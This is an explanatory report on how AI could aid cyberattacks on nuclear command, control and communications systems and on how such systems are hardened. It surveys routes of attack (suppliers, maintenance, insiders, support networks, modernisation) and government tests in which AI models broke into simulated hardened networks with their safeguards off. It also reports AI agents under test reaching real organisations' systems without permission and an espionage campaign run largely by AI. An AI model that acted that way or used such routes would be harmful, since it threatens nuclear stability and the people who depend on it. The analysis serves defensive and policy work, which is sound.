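# AI-Enabled Cyberattack and the Hardening of Nuclear Command Systems

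## Nuclear command, the second strike and cyberattack

A nuclear command system consists of the sensors, command posts, communications, procedures and people that a country's leaders use to learn of an attack and order nuclear forces to act. American documents use the abbreviation NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Much of the system consists of computers and the links between them, so someone who can break into computers may be able to interfere with it. Artificial intelligence can help attackers break in and help defenders keep them out.

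### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by convincing them that it would fail or bring them too much harm. Nuclear-armed states rely mainly on the threat of harm. Each threatens to answer a nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons, which is credible only if enough weapons, and the means to order their use, would survive the attack. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. As long as two powers could each still do unacceptable damage after a first strike, striking first would be suicidal.

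Lalwani and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see three ways to take away a country's ability to retaliate. An attacker can destroy the weapons, which requires finding every silo, submarine and mobile launcher and hitting them almost simultaneously. It can disable the command system, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it can intercept the missiles launched in reply.

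An attacker trying to destroy the weapons has almost no room for error. Winter-Levy says a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one boat would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Interception is uneconomical because decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Damage to the command system, which can look like an easier target, may not be permanent the way the destruction of a missile is. A crew that loses contact for an hour may regain it in the next, and some states give their forces fallback orders in case contact never returns. Winter-Levy suggested to 80,000 Hours that a cyberattack might mostly delay the victim's response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

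How long the command system has to last depends on when leaders intend to retaliate. Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an option between these, launching after the first detonations. (He calls this "launch under attack", a phrase some writers use for launches before any impact.) The US government keeps its choice deliberately ambiguous. If a state relies on launch on warning, the worst thing an intruder in its computer network can do is probably to put false data on a screen. If it plans to ride out the attack, it has more time to check the data, and the greater concern is whether any communications will still work afterwards.

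### The path of one order

The United States has published enough about its system to show how an order travels. If Russia launched land-based missiles at North America, infrared satellites would detect the hot exhaust within minutes. Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere would pick up the missiles in mid-flight. This would happen 10 to 20 minutes after launch, according to *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, by the former Pentagon official Harvey (2019).

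Staff in Colorado Springs and at other sites then assess whether the attack is real and how large it is. They look for agreement between two sources that rest on different physics, such as heat seen from orbit and radar echoes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, calls this "dual phenomenology". Hays recounts two accidental false warnings of a Soviet attack, caused by a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980, that pushed US forces to a higher state of alert. An intruder with enough access might try to produce the same display on purpose, but would have to fool both kinds of sensor or tamper with their data where they are combined.

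A serious warning sets off a series of conferences over secure lines. Participants assess the sensor data in the early conferences, coordinate a response in later ones, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Across the series, the calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces.

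Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers can offer counsel, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces. The president chooses from prepared strike plans or plans that Strategic Command adapts to the crisis. A missile from Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive. If radar confirms the attack 10 to 20 minutes into the flight, only 10 to 20 minutes remain to confer, decide and transmit the order if the president wants to launch US missiles from their silos before the warheads land. Harvey describes a worse case, in which a quiet submarine near the east coast fires a cruise missile at Washington with almost no warning. He says planners never adequately solved this problem.

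To authenticate the order, the president proves his identity with codes from the "biscuit", a card he keeps on or near him. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The order goes first to one of a handful of people, depending on who is alive and reachable. Harvey lists the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command centre, and the senior officer aboard an airborne command post.

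Staff then turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio, and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. Submarines depend on very low frequencies because these signals penetrate seawater, and a submarine that surfaced to listen would give away its position. Harvey adds that the US system is designed to have at least two survivable and physically distinct links between the president and the forces.

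Finally, the crews carry out the order. They check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together at the critical steps. On most US weapons, an electronic lock called the permissive action link also prevents arming without the right code. Bombers can still turn back after this point, but ballistic missiles cannot.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the basic requirement for nuclear command as "always/never". An order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever detonate without one. These two requirements are in tension because an attacker could jam any check designed to stop a forged order, and so block a genuine one.

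### How many systems, and which forces

The widely cited figure of more than 150 component systems, which Lalwani repeated to 80,000 Hours, is out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gave an estimate of 204 in May 2025 and 250 by August. The January 2026 edition keeps the figure of 250, still with the caution that this is what "some estimate".

The increase of 46 systems in one summer probably reflects a change in where somebody drew the boundary, rather than new systems fielded by the Pentagon. That boundary is hard to draw. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, puts the US Air Force's share alone at over 100 systems and adds that a "staggering number" of conventional networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear system without formally belonging to it. This matters because defenders cannot protect a component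 that is missing from the inventory.

Countries also differ in what their command systems have to reach. The United States keeps a triad of missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain keeps its nuclear missiles only on submarines. Russia and China place some of their missiles on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding.

Silos are easy to connect by cable, but an attacker knows where they are, which puts pressure on a president to launch early. Submarines relieve that pressure, and Harvey argues that the growing share of US warheads at sea gives the president a real option to ride out an attack. But submarines are harder to communicate with. This problem is most serious for Britain, which has no other nuclear force to use if it loses contact with them. Missiles carried on trucks need communication links that still work after the trucks have scattered into the countryside.

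### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and air gaps

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working means of using it, and a patch is a change that removes it. A flaw can go unnoticed for years, and someone who finds it may still need weeks to build a reliable exploit. A patch protects a machine only once somebody installs it, which can take hours on an office network. But satellites and other components of nuclear command systems go through formal certification, which Hays describes as a rigorous process to make sure that they perform exactly as intended. Any change to certified software presumably means more testing, and the flaw stays open in the meantime.

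An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. It closes the most convenient way in but leaves others open, because software updates, replacement parts and maintenance staff with portable drives still have to cross it.

The system's age also gives it some protection. Many US components began as analogue equipment, which Hays considers less exposed to some modern kinds of attack. He sees the growing risk where new digital parts connect to old ones. Modernisation will create many such connections. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Pentagon will spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising the system from 2025 through 2034.

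Break-ins can be used for cyber espionage, which copies information and leaves the system running, or for cyber disruption, which stops the system, slows it or corrupts what it reports. Harvey's sketch of how a modern war might escalate lists peacetime cyber surveillance at the start and attacks on satellites, by cyber or physical means, several steps later.

Spying on a rival's nuclear command and disrupting it can begin with the same intrusion. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disruption would probably require persistent access to the rival's networks, meaning access that the attacker maintains until it is needed. Spies also want persistent access, so a defender who finds an intruder can see how far the intruder got but usually has to guess at the purpose.

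### A ratio of costs

People often ask whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in cyberspace. The offence–defence balance makes the question more exact. It is how much an attacker must spend to succeed against a given target, compared with what the defender must spend to stop it:

balance = attacker's cost of succeeding ÷ defender's cost of stopping the attack

A value above 1 favours the defender. In an invented example, if $10 million of protection on a relay station forces an attacker to spend $50 million, the balance is 5. If the attacker can get around the same protection for $1 million, the balance is 0.1. Costs here include skilled people, time and inside knowledge as well as money. The balance does not predict who wins, because a rich state that badly wants to get in may spend five times as much as the defender.

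In missile defence, for example, decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors, which favours whoever is launching the missiles. In a second strike, that is the victim of the first strike, so cheap offence helps to preserve deterrence. Cheap offence weakens deterrence in a cyberattack on nuclear command, because there the attacker is trying to prevent retaliation.

This ratio changes with the target and with what the attacker wants. A thief who wants documents needs one way in and can try again if an attempt fails. A state that wants to prevent nuclear retaliation has to block enough links at one chosen moment, against a defender who keeps duplicates on different frequencies and software. It also has to be very confident beforehand that the attack will work. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that such a state cannot rehearse on the real network, since a test might look like the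 opening of a first strike. It has to practise on a model built from whatever it knows about a secret system.

All this raises the attacker's costs well above those of ordinary crime. The defender's costs are also unusual, because some of the equipment dates from the 1960s and, as Harvey notes, several military services and agencies each buy their own parts of the system.

A general finding that AI has made break-ins cheaper or patching faster does not directly apply to a submarine's radio receiver. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Formal models can narrow that question, but they also require the costs of attacking and defending a particular target.

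### What the person hardening the system has to ask

Hardening a nuclear command system, or judging whether someone else has done it well, involves a series of questions whose order matters because each answer limits what comes after it.

1. Which functions must keep working, for how long, and for which forces? A state that means to ride out an attack can do without some things that launch on warning requires.
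2. Who is the attacker, what can it do with the help of AI, and how sure of success would it have to be before it acted?
3. For each essential component, can the defender keep the cost of attack above what that attacker would pay, even as AI improves?
4. Which protections do the most for the money: sounder software and hardware, more careful vetting of people, separate channels, or fallback orders? And is there any place inside the system where AI itself would do more good than harm?
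5. What test could show that the protections do not work?
6. How will rivals react to hardening that they can see only in part, and what will they conclude when they find an intruder in their own networks?

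## What must keep working, and how it could be attacked

### Always and never

*Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter, 2016) calls the "always" half of the always/never requirement positive control and the "never" half negative control. It divides cyberattacks along the same line into disabling attacks, which stop weapons or communications from working, and enabling attacks, which help cause a launch or an explosion, for instance by making a warning system report missiles that do not exist. A state planning a first strike would want a disabling attack. It would have little reason to attempt an enabling one, but a terrorist group might, and a clumsy intruder might cause a launch by mistake.

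The two requirements also conflict over how ready the weapons should be. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that weapons ready to launch immediately are more likely to go off inadvertently. But if a state disconnects its weapons from the command system and adds layers of safeguards, an enemy has a better chance of destroying or deactivating them in a crisis.

Protecting against forged launch orders can make genuine ones less likely to get through. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two independent links carry launch orders, and each has a 10% chance of failing when needed and a 0.1% chance of delivering a forged order that appears genuine. If crews act on an order from either link, a genuine order fails only when both links do, which is 1% of the time, but an attacker has two chances to get a forgery through and succeeds about 0.2% of the time.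 If crews require the same order from both links, forgeries succeed once in a million attempts, but genuine orders fail 19% of the time, and an attacker can block all launch orders by jamming one link.

A third link helps. If crews act when any two of the three links agree, genuine orders fail 2.8% of the time and forgeries succeed about three times in a million. These figures assume that the links fail independently, but a competent attacker would try to make them fail together. Extra links also cost money, and Lindsay adds that they often give the staff who run them more information to process.

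*Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict* (Matteucci 2021), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists the Pentagon's five functions of nuclear command: monitoring the situation, making decisions, directing the forces, planning, and managing the forces (which includes training, maintenance and logistics). In the first hour of a nuclear war, planning and maintenance could probably stop without much harm. But an attacker who corrupts them months earlier could leave the president with a flawed strike plan, or crews with equipment that fails when they need it.

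Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, recommends that designers start by defining the minimum the system has to do. He builds on the "thin line", the part of the system that keeps the president and senior commanders connected under any threat, including nuclear attack. He suggests the minimum might leave out a bomber crew's ability to report damage or receive new targets in flight. He would keep the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding until it has gone through the physical conditions of delivery, because they protect the "never" half of the requirement, even though they add complexity.

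### The time budget

A state that means to launch on warning has to finish several steps before the first warheads land:

time to spare = flight time − (detection + conference + transmission + launch)

A missile from Russia takes 30 minutes to arrive. If radar confirms the attack after 10 minutes, the fast end of Harvey's range, leaders have 20 minutes left to respond. They take 10 to confer and decide. Sending the order, carrying it out and getting their own missiles clear of the silos takes another 5, which leaves 5 to spare. If an intruder adds 15 minutes of delay, the warheads arrive 10 minutes before the missiles are clear. The steps run in sequence, so slowing any one of them is enough, as the blogger pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

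The budget can also fail without an intruder. The political scientists Lieber and Press, whose work pimpale summarises, expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to take in a warning and respond. With 15 minutes for the conference instead of 10, the margin is zero. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast could reach even inland targets in about 10 minutes, so the conference alone would take up the whole flight. (The post as a whole is speculative.)

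A short delay matters much less to a submarine force that can wait. If its crews can still carry out an order three days after the attack, a 15-minute delay uses up about a third of one per cent of the available time. Only a loss of contact lasting for days would prevent them from responding.

How much an attacker gains from delay therefore depends on the victim's plans. A 1981 US presidential directive set a policy of not relying on irrevocable launches on warning, and a White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating. Soviet planners also tended to favour absorbing an attack before retaliating, partly because their radars were too far from the American missile fields to confirm a warning in time. But pimpale sees both Russia and China moving towards launch on warning. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use on reliable information about a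 massive launch, and a Chinese military text describes retaliating before enemy warheads explode. If practice follows these documents, both countries are becoming more vulnerable to delays and false data.

Checking for tampering also takes time. Lin argues that short timelines raise cyber risk because a few more minutes may bring evidence that a warning was false and let operators find out whether someone has altered the data. A president with 5 minutes to spare can't do much of this checking, and if staff add a 10-minute check to guard against false alarms, that check uses up the spare time.

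### What each kind of interference would do

The table sets four functions on the path of a launch order against four things an intruder might achieve.

| Function | Loss | Delay | False information | Espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Leaders learn of the attack only when warheads land | Less time to decide, perhaps none | A phantom attack prompts a launch, or a real attack stays hidden | The rival learns which launches the sensors would miss |
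| Conference | Leaders cannot consult, or nobody can reach the president | The decision comes too late for missiles in silos | Leaders pick the wrong response or blame the wrong country | The rival learns what leaders intend; a leak puts them under outside pressure |
| Transmission | Surviving forces never receive the order | Fatal for silos under attack, minor for submarines that can wait | Crews act on a forged order, or stop trusting genuine ones | The rival learns which links to block |
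| Execution | Weapons fail to launch or to work | Missiles and bombers are still on the ground when warheads land | Weapons miss their targets, or crews believe that broken equipment works | The rival learns how to find or defeat the weapons |

Some of this harm could stay hidden until a crisis. Matteucci imagines a country that tampers with components for several American submarines while they are under construction. The submarines pass every exercise, and the president and Strategic Command believe their communications links to them are sound. In a crisis, the other country disables those links.

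The public evidence is strongest for espionage, which Futter considers by far the biggest part of the problem. In 1986 an administrator discovered that a German hacker working for the KGB had broken into US military and research computers in search of material on nuclear weapons and missile defence. In 2011 attackers used information-stealing software against contractors building Britain's nuclear missile submarines. Neither case involved interference with a launch order, but a saboteur would need stolen designs and procedures first.

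### Three failures that were not attacks

Most of what the public knows about failures in nuclear command comes from accidents. In the training-tape alarm of 9 November 1979, simulated data showing a mass attack got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The computers then passed the false picture widely through the command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

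The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of a Soviet attack. He was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Staff at the warning centre had meanwhile checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

In the 1979 accident, several command posts saw the same false attack on their screens because all the screens took their data from the same computer. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that the attack was real. Checking the sensors exposed the mistake. NORAD responded by building a site for developing and testing software away from the live system.

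The faulty chip of June 1980 was in a communications computer. It produced false signs of an attack on 3 June and again on 6 June, while staff were running tests. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the day of the second alarm, reported that some bomber crews had scrambled and started their engines.

Here the sensors worked correctly, and the error arose when the computer prepared messages for other command posts. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree gives no direct protection against such a fault, because it occurs after the sensors have reported. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and began checking outgoing messages for errors. This is a sensible remedy for a broken chip but a weaker one against an intruder, who could write a false message that passes the error check. GAO testified in 1985 that false events had continued despite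 the repairs, and that NORAD had trouble changing its software because the system did not keep its functions separate.

Later accounts sometimes mix these events up. Futter, for example, dates the training-tape alarm to October 1979. The National Security Archive records a false alarm on 3 October, but it came from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, that mistook an object falling from orbit for a submarine-launched missile.

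In the third failure, in October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles. Lin says the outage lasted an hour and blames an improperly installed circuit card. An hour is twice the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If an attack had come during the outage, those crews could not have launched the missiles on warning, though another command post might have been able to reach them. Futter also mentions a suggestion that the missiles may have been open to unauthorised launch during the outage, in which case the fault put both halves of the always/never requirement at risk.

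Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann: "If an event can happen accidentally, it often could be caused intentionally." Accidents are worth studying for that reason, but none of these three accidents shows that an outsider could cause such a failure at a chosen time.

### Ways in

An attacker could reach the system through its suppliers, maintenance, staff, connected support systems, or newly digitised equipment. AI changes the effort each route requires by a different amount.

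Missiles, submarines and aircraft contain electronics and software from many suppliers, and Lin counts each one as a possible way in for an attacker. Futter writes that in the 1980s the CIA fed defective chips and rewritten software into the Soviet military industry, although historians still dispute how much damage this did. Experts also told him in confidence that some nuclear-armed states use hardware and software developed abroad in their weapons and command systems. An attacker who obtains a supplier's program can use AI to search it for flaws much more cheaply than a team of specialists could. But the attacker can't tell from the program alone which submarine it ends up on or what is connected to it, and someone still has to get an altered part past inspection.

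Maintenance gives people a legitimate reason to open equipment, replace parts and load new software. Old equipment makes their work harder to supervise. Matteucci describes components with brittle code, missing design documents and operating systems that few programmers still learn. When a component behaves unexpectedly, staff may be unable to tell a malfunction from sabotage. An AI system that can interpret obsolete code removes some of the protection of obscurity, but only if the attacker has a copy of the code. It could also help the defender's engineers, who already have access to the equipment.

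A trusted employee can do harm deliberately or by accident. Lin considers deliberate harm the hardest threat to address in the nuclear weapons laboratories, where scientists judge the condition of old warheads largely from computer simulations. Someone with the right clearances could quietly alter the programs or data behind those judgements. AI makes it easier to search public records and stolen files for people who have access, and to work out which of them might be careless, indebted or angry. A recruiter still has to win the person over, and the person has to get past guards, colleagues and rules that require two people to be present.

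Support systems handle logistics, spare parts, fuel and office work. Many run on ordinary commercial software and connect to the internet, directly or through a supplier, so AI can probably help an attacker more here than anywhere else. After intruders used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers in 2020, the US Department of Energy said that the malicious code had stayed in its business networks, away from its nuclear security work. Lin is wary of such statements because specialists have often found that supposedly separate networks were not completely separate. Even complete separation would leave the support systems themselves exposed. An attacker who corrupted a logistics database could not send a launch order, but could keep a bomber on the ground by preventing it from getting a part it needed.

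The last route is one that the United States is widening itself. Many senior officers have called the cyber threat to the present system "fairly minimal", and Lin gives an explanation that differs a little from the usual one about old technology. In his view the main protection comes from fixed wiring between pairs of sites, which leaves the system largely disconnected from everything else. The military has put even newly modernised components into this old layout. In 2014, the head of Strategic Command told Congress that the military was moving to a national network built on internet protocols. (Dual-use command systems, which also serve conventional forces, add further connections.)

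Lin expects the greater complexity to matter at least as much as the new connections, because a more complex program has more places for flaws and takes longer to check. New equipment is also most vulnerable before its users have had time to find its faults. He cites a federal audit of conventional and other weapons under development, in which testers took control of systems with relatively simple tools and went largely unnoticed. Modernisation probably also makes AI more useful to the attacker, because a network that uses common protocols resembles systems that anyone can study. Custom circuits from the 1960s are harder to study because their drawings are classified, and AI can't use those drawings unless the attacker has stolen them.

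### What an air gap stops

An air gap keeps out anyone who can work only over the internet, which includes most criminals. It also hinders an intruder whose code is already inside. Lindsay notes that attackers running a sensitive operation need to receive progress reports and send new instructions. Without a connection, they have to decide nearly everything in advance or find someone who can repeatedly carry data across the gap.

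Stuxnet, malicious code that Lindsay attributes to the United States and Israel, crossed such a gap and damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. Futter writes that an employee probably carried it in unknowingly on a USB drive or something similar. It interfered first with the valves controlling gas flow into the centrifuges and later with the equipment that set their speed. One of its architects said the hope was that the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence.

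The operation took years, and the attackers mapped the plant's systems in detail beforehand. It may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme only temporarily.

Stuxnet therefore proves that a determined state can get destructive code across an air gap. It is weaker evidence that such code could support a first strike. The code at Natanz could do its damage slowly and at any time, and breaking only some of the centrifuges was still useful. In a first strike, the code would have to work quickly and at a chosen time, and partial success would not be enough. An air gap makes it harder to time the code or to check beforehand that it is in place. Lindsay expects an attack on the command system of a working nuclear force to be even harder than Stuxnet, which targeted only nuclear fuel production.

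He says such an attack would take long reconnaissance, technical knowledge of the particular system, testing and rehearsal (which the attacker cannot do on the real network), and an understanding of how the people on the other side behave when their equipment fails. AI could speed up reconnaissance where the material is already digital and accessible. Once specialists have a system's code or designs, it could also help them analyse the system and build a model of it for practice. But if the attackers have the wrong wiring diagram, their model may be wrong however quickly AI helps them build it. Predicting how a submarine crew would respond if messages stopped arriving requires knowing its orders and training, which states keep secret.

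Lindsay concludes that few actors could attempt a cyberattack on nuclear command systems, and that those who did would most likely be nuclear powers with other military means in reserve in case it failed. In a post, pimpale argues that AI gives a first striker the most direct help in defeating launch on warning through attacks on command and warning software, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. The post also describes these as the attacks whose success is the hardest to guarantee. A defender who discovers someone probing its systems may raise the alert level, which usually means sending more submarines to sea and moving truck-mounted missiles out of their garrisons.

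## What AI systems can do in a cyberattack

The most careful public measurements of what an attacker could do with AI come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. It gives a model a goal on one and counts how often the model achieves it without human help.

### A weakly defended company

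"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

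The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But AISI warns that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates, so a defender who watches only for new product names will miss some of the progress.

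Small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 30% of the time. Raising that chance to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. At 98.4% per step, an attack of 100 steps would succeed only about 20% of the time. In practice, steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry.

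The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no active defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to their networks.

### A hardened company

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker to find. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

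In December 2026 the institute published the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run, 11 and 12 respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The "five hours" in the headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

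How the models got in probably matters more than the score. AISI gave them only an objective, and they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, where the designers had arranged the flaws in sequence.

Several things made Zero Energy easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the training and monitoring meant to stop them from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though it did not give them login credentials, as Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest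 cybersecurity simulation* explains.

AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the models' test results. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

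Zero Energy runs entirely on its own premises, with no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual for a company today. A classified network is probably more like that than an ordinary office network is. But Zero Energy lacks the decades-old equipment that is common in nuclear command systems.

### Industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Of the systems in the public tests, they are the most similar to specialised military hardware, because they use uncommon equipment and mistakes can have physical effects.

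AISI tests whether AI models can attack an industrial control system with "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

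Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, tested ten models on planning attacks in autumn 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so nobody else can check this difference. The models also received information about their targets that an attacker on nuclear command would have to steal, and they never had to carry out a plan.

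Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey of industrial operators by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. ("OT" means operational technology, the machinery side of a plant.) In the survey, 44% of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as a way in for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier. The survey's author argues that obscurity no longer protects a device because scanning is now automated.

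That argument applies to equipment that a scanner can reach, which excludes most of a nuclear command system. The survey's figures on compromised portable media, such as the USB drives and engineers' laptops that carry updates into isolated plants, are more relevant. The share of operators naming such media rose from 15% to 24%, but their reports do not show how much of the rise AI caused.

### How fast the attacker improves

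AISI also keeps a collection of shorter tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

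In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the doubling time is d months, growth over t months is:

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in a similar way, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

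Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they began a faster trend or were an isolated jump. Two models are little evidence of a new trend, and the collection also has few hard tasks. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and both models solved nearly all six every time. AISI therefore can't measure how far the models' abilities extend beyond its hardest tasks.

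AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The limit keeps scores comparable from year to year, but the scores understate what a model could do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

These trends are hard to apply to military equipment because it stays in service for a long time. Over ten years, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 33,000, and one of 4.7 months by about 48 million. Neither number is a credible forecast. A designer would do better to assume that, at some point during the equipment's life, attackers will no longer be limited mainly by their skill at finding software flaws, and to ask what else could stop them.

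### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI ranks its models by how much harm their skills could do, and "Critical" is the highest level. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) describes a model at this level for cyberattacks as one that can independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets.

A model could finish The Last Ones without meeting that description, because the designers built a route through the range. To reach "Critical", a model has to find its own way into a system built to keep intruders out. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026. AISI's Zero Energy results came almost three months later, and its researchers said the results supported the placement for both Astra models.

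In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite". Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so what human experts find difficult may be a poor guide to whether a command system would withstand an attack by a model.

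The public version of Astra has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that it refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards make the model much less useful to criminals, but they would matter less to a government that can train its own model without them.

### What attackers already do with AI

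In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had used its AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale campaign of its kind "conducted almost entirely by AI". It describes a pattern in which the AI does much of the work of an intrusion and people step in only at critical decisions. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments, so it has some interest in a dramatic account.

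In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing also reached real organisations' systems without permission. The NCSC called such incidents "a serious reminder" of the risks.

Criminals and spies have taken up tools that connect a language model to existing attack software. CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks, has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, according to its notice *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, using the same techniques and exploiting the same kinds of flaw as before.

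This seems to conflict with Zero Energy, where the models worked out their own way in. The difference is probably that most attackers are not using the best models. The FBI examined attackers' copies of one popular tool and found that most ran on Chinese models, mainly a cheap family from DeepSeek, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. In some of these intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to holding high-level access in under three hours. They produced a lot of suspicious traffic but moved too fast for defenders to organise a response.

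### When other states could have similar tools

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor it or take it back. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. A state without leading AI companies therefore has to wait, at most, roughly as long as it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed model's skill.

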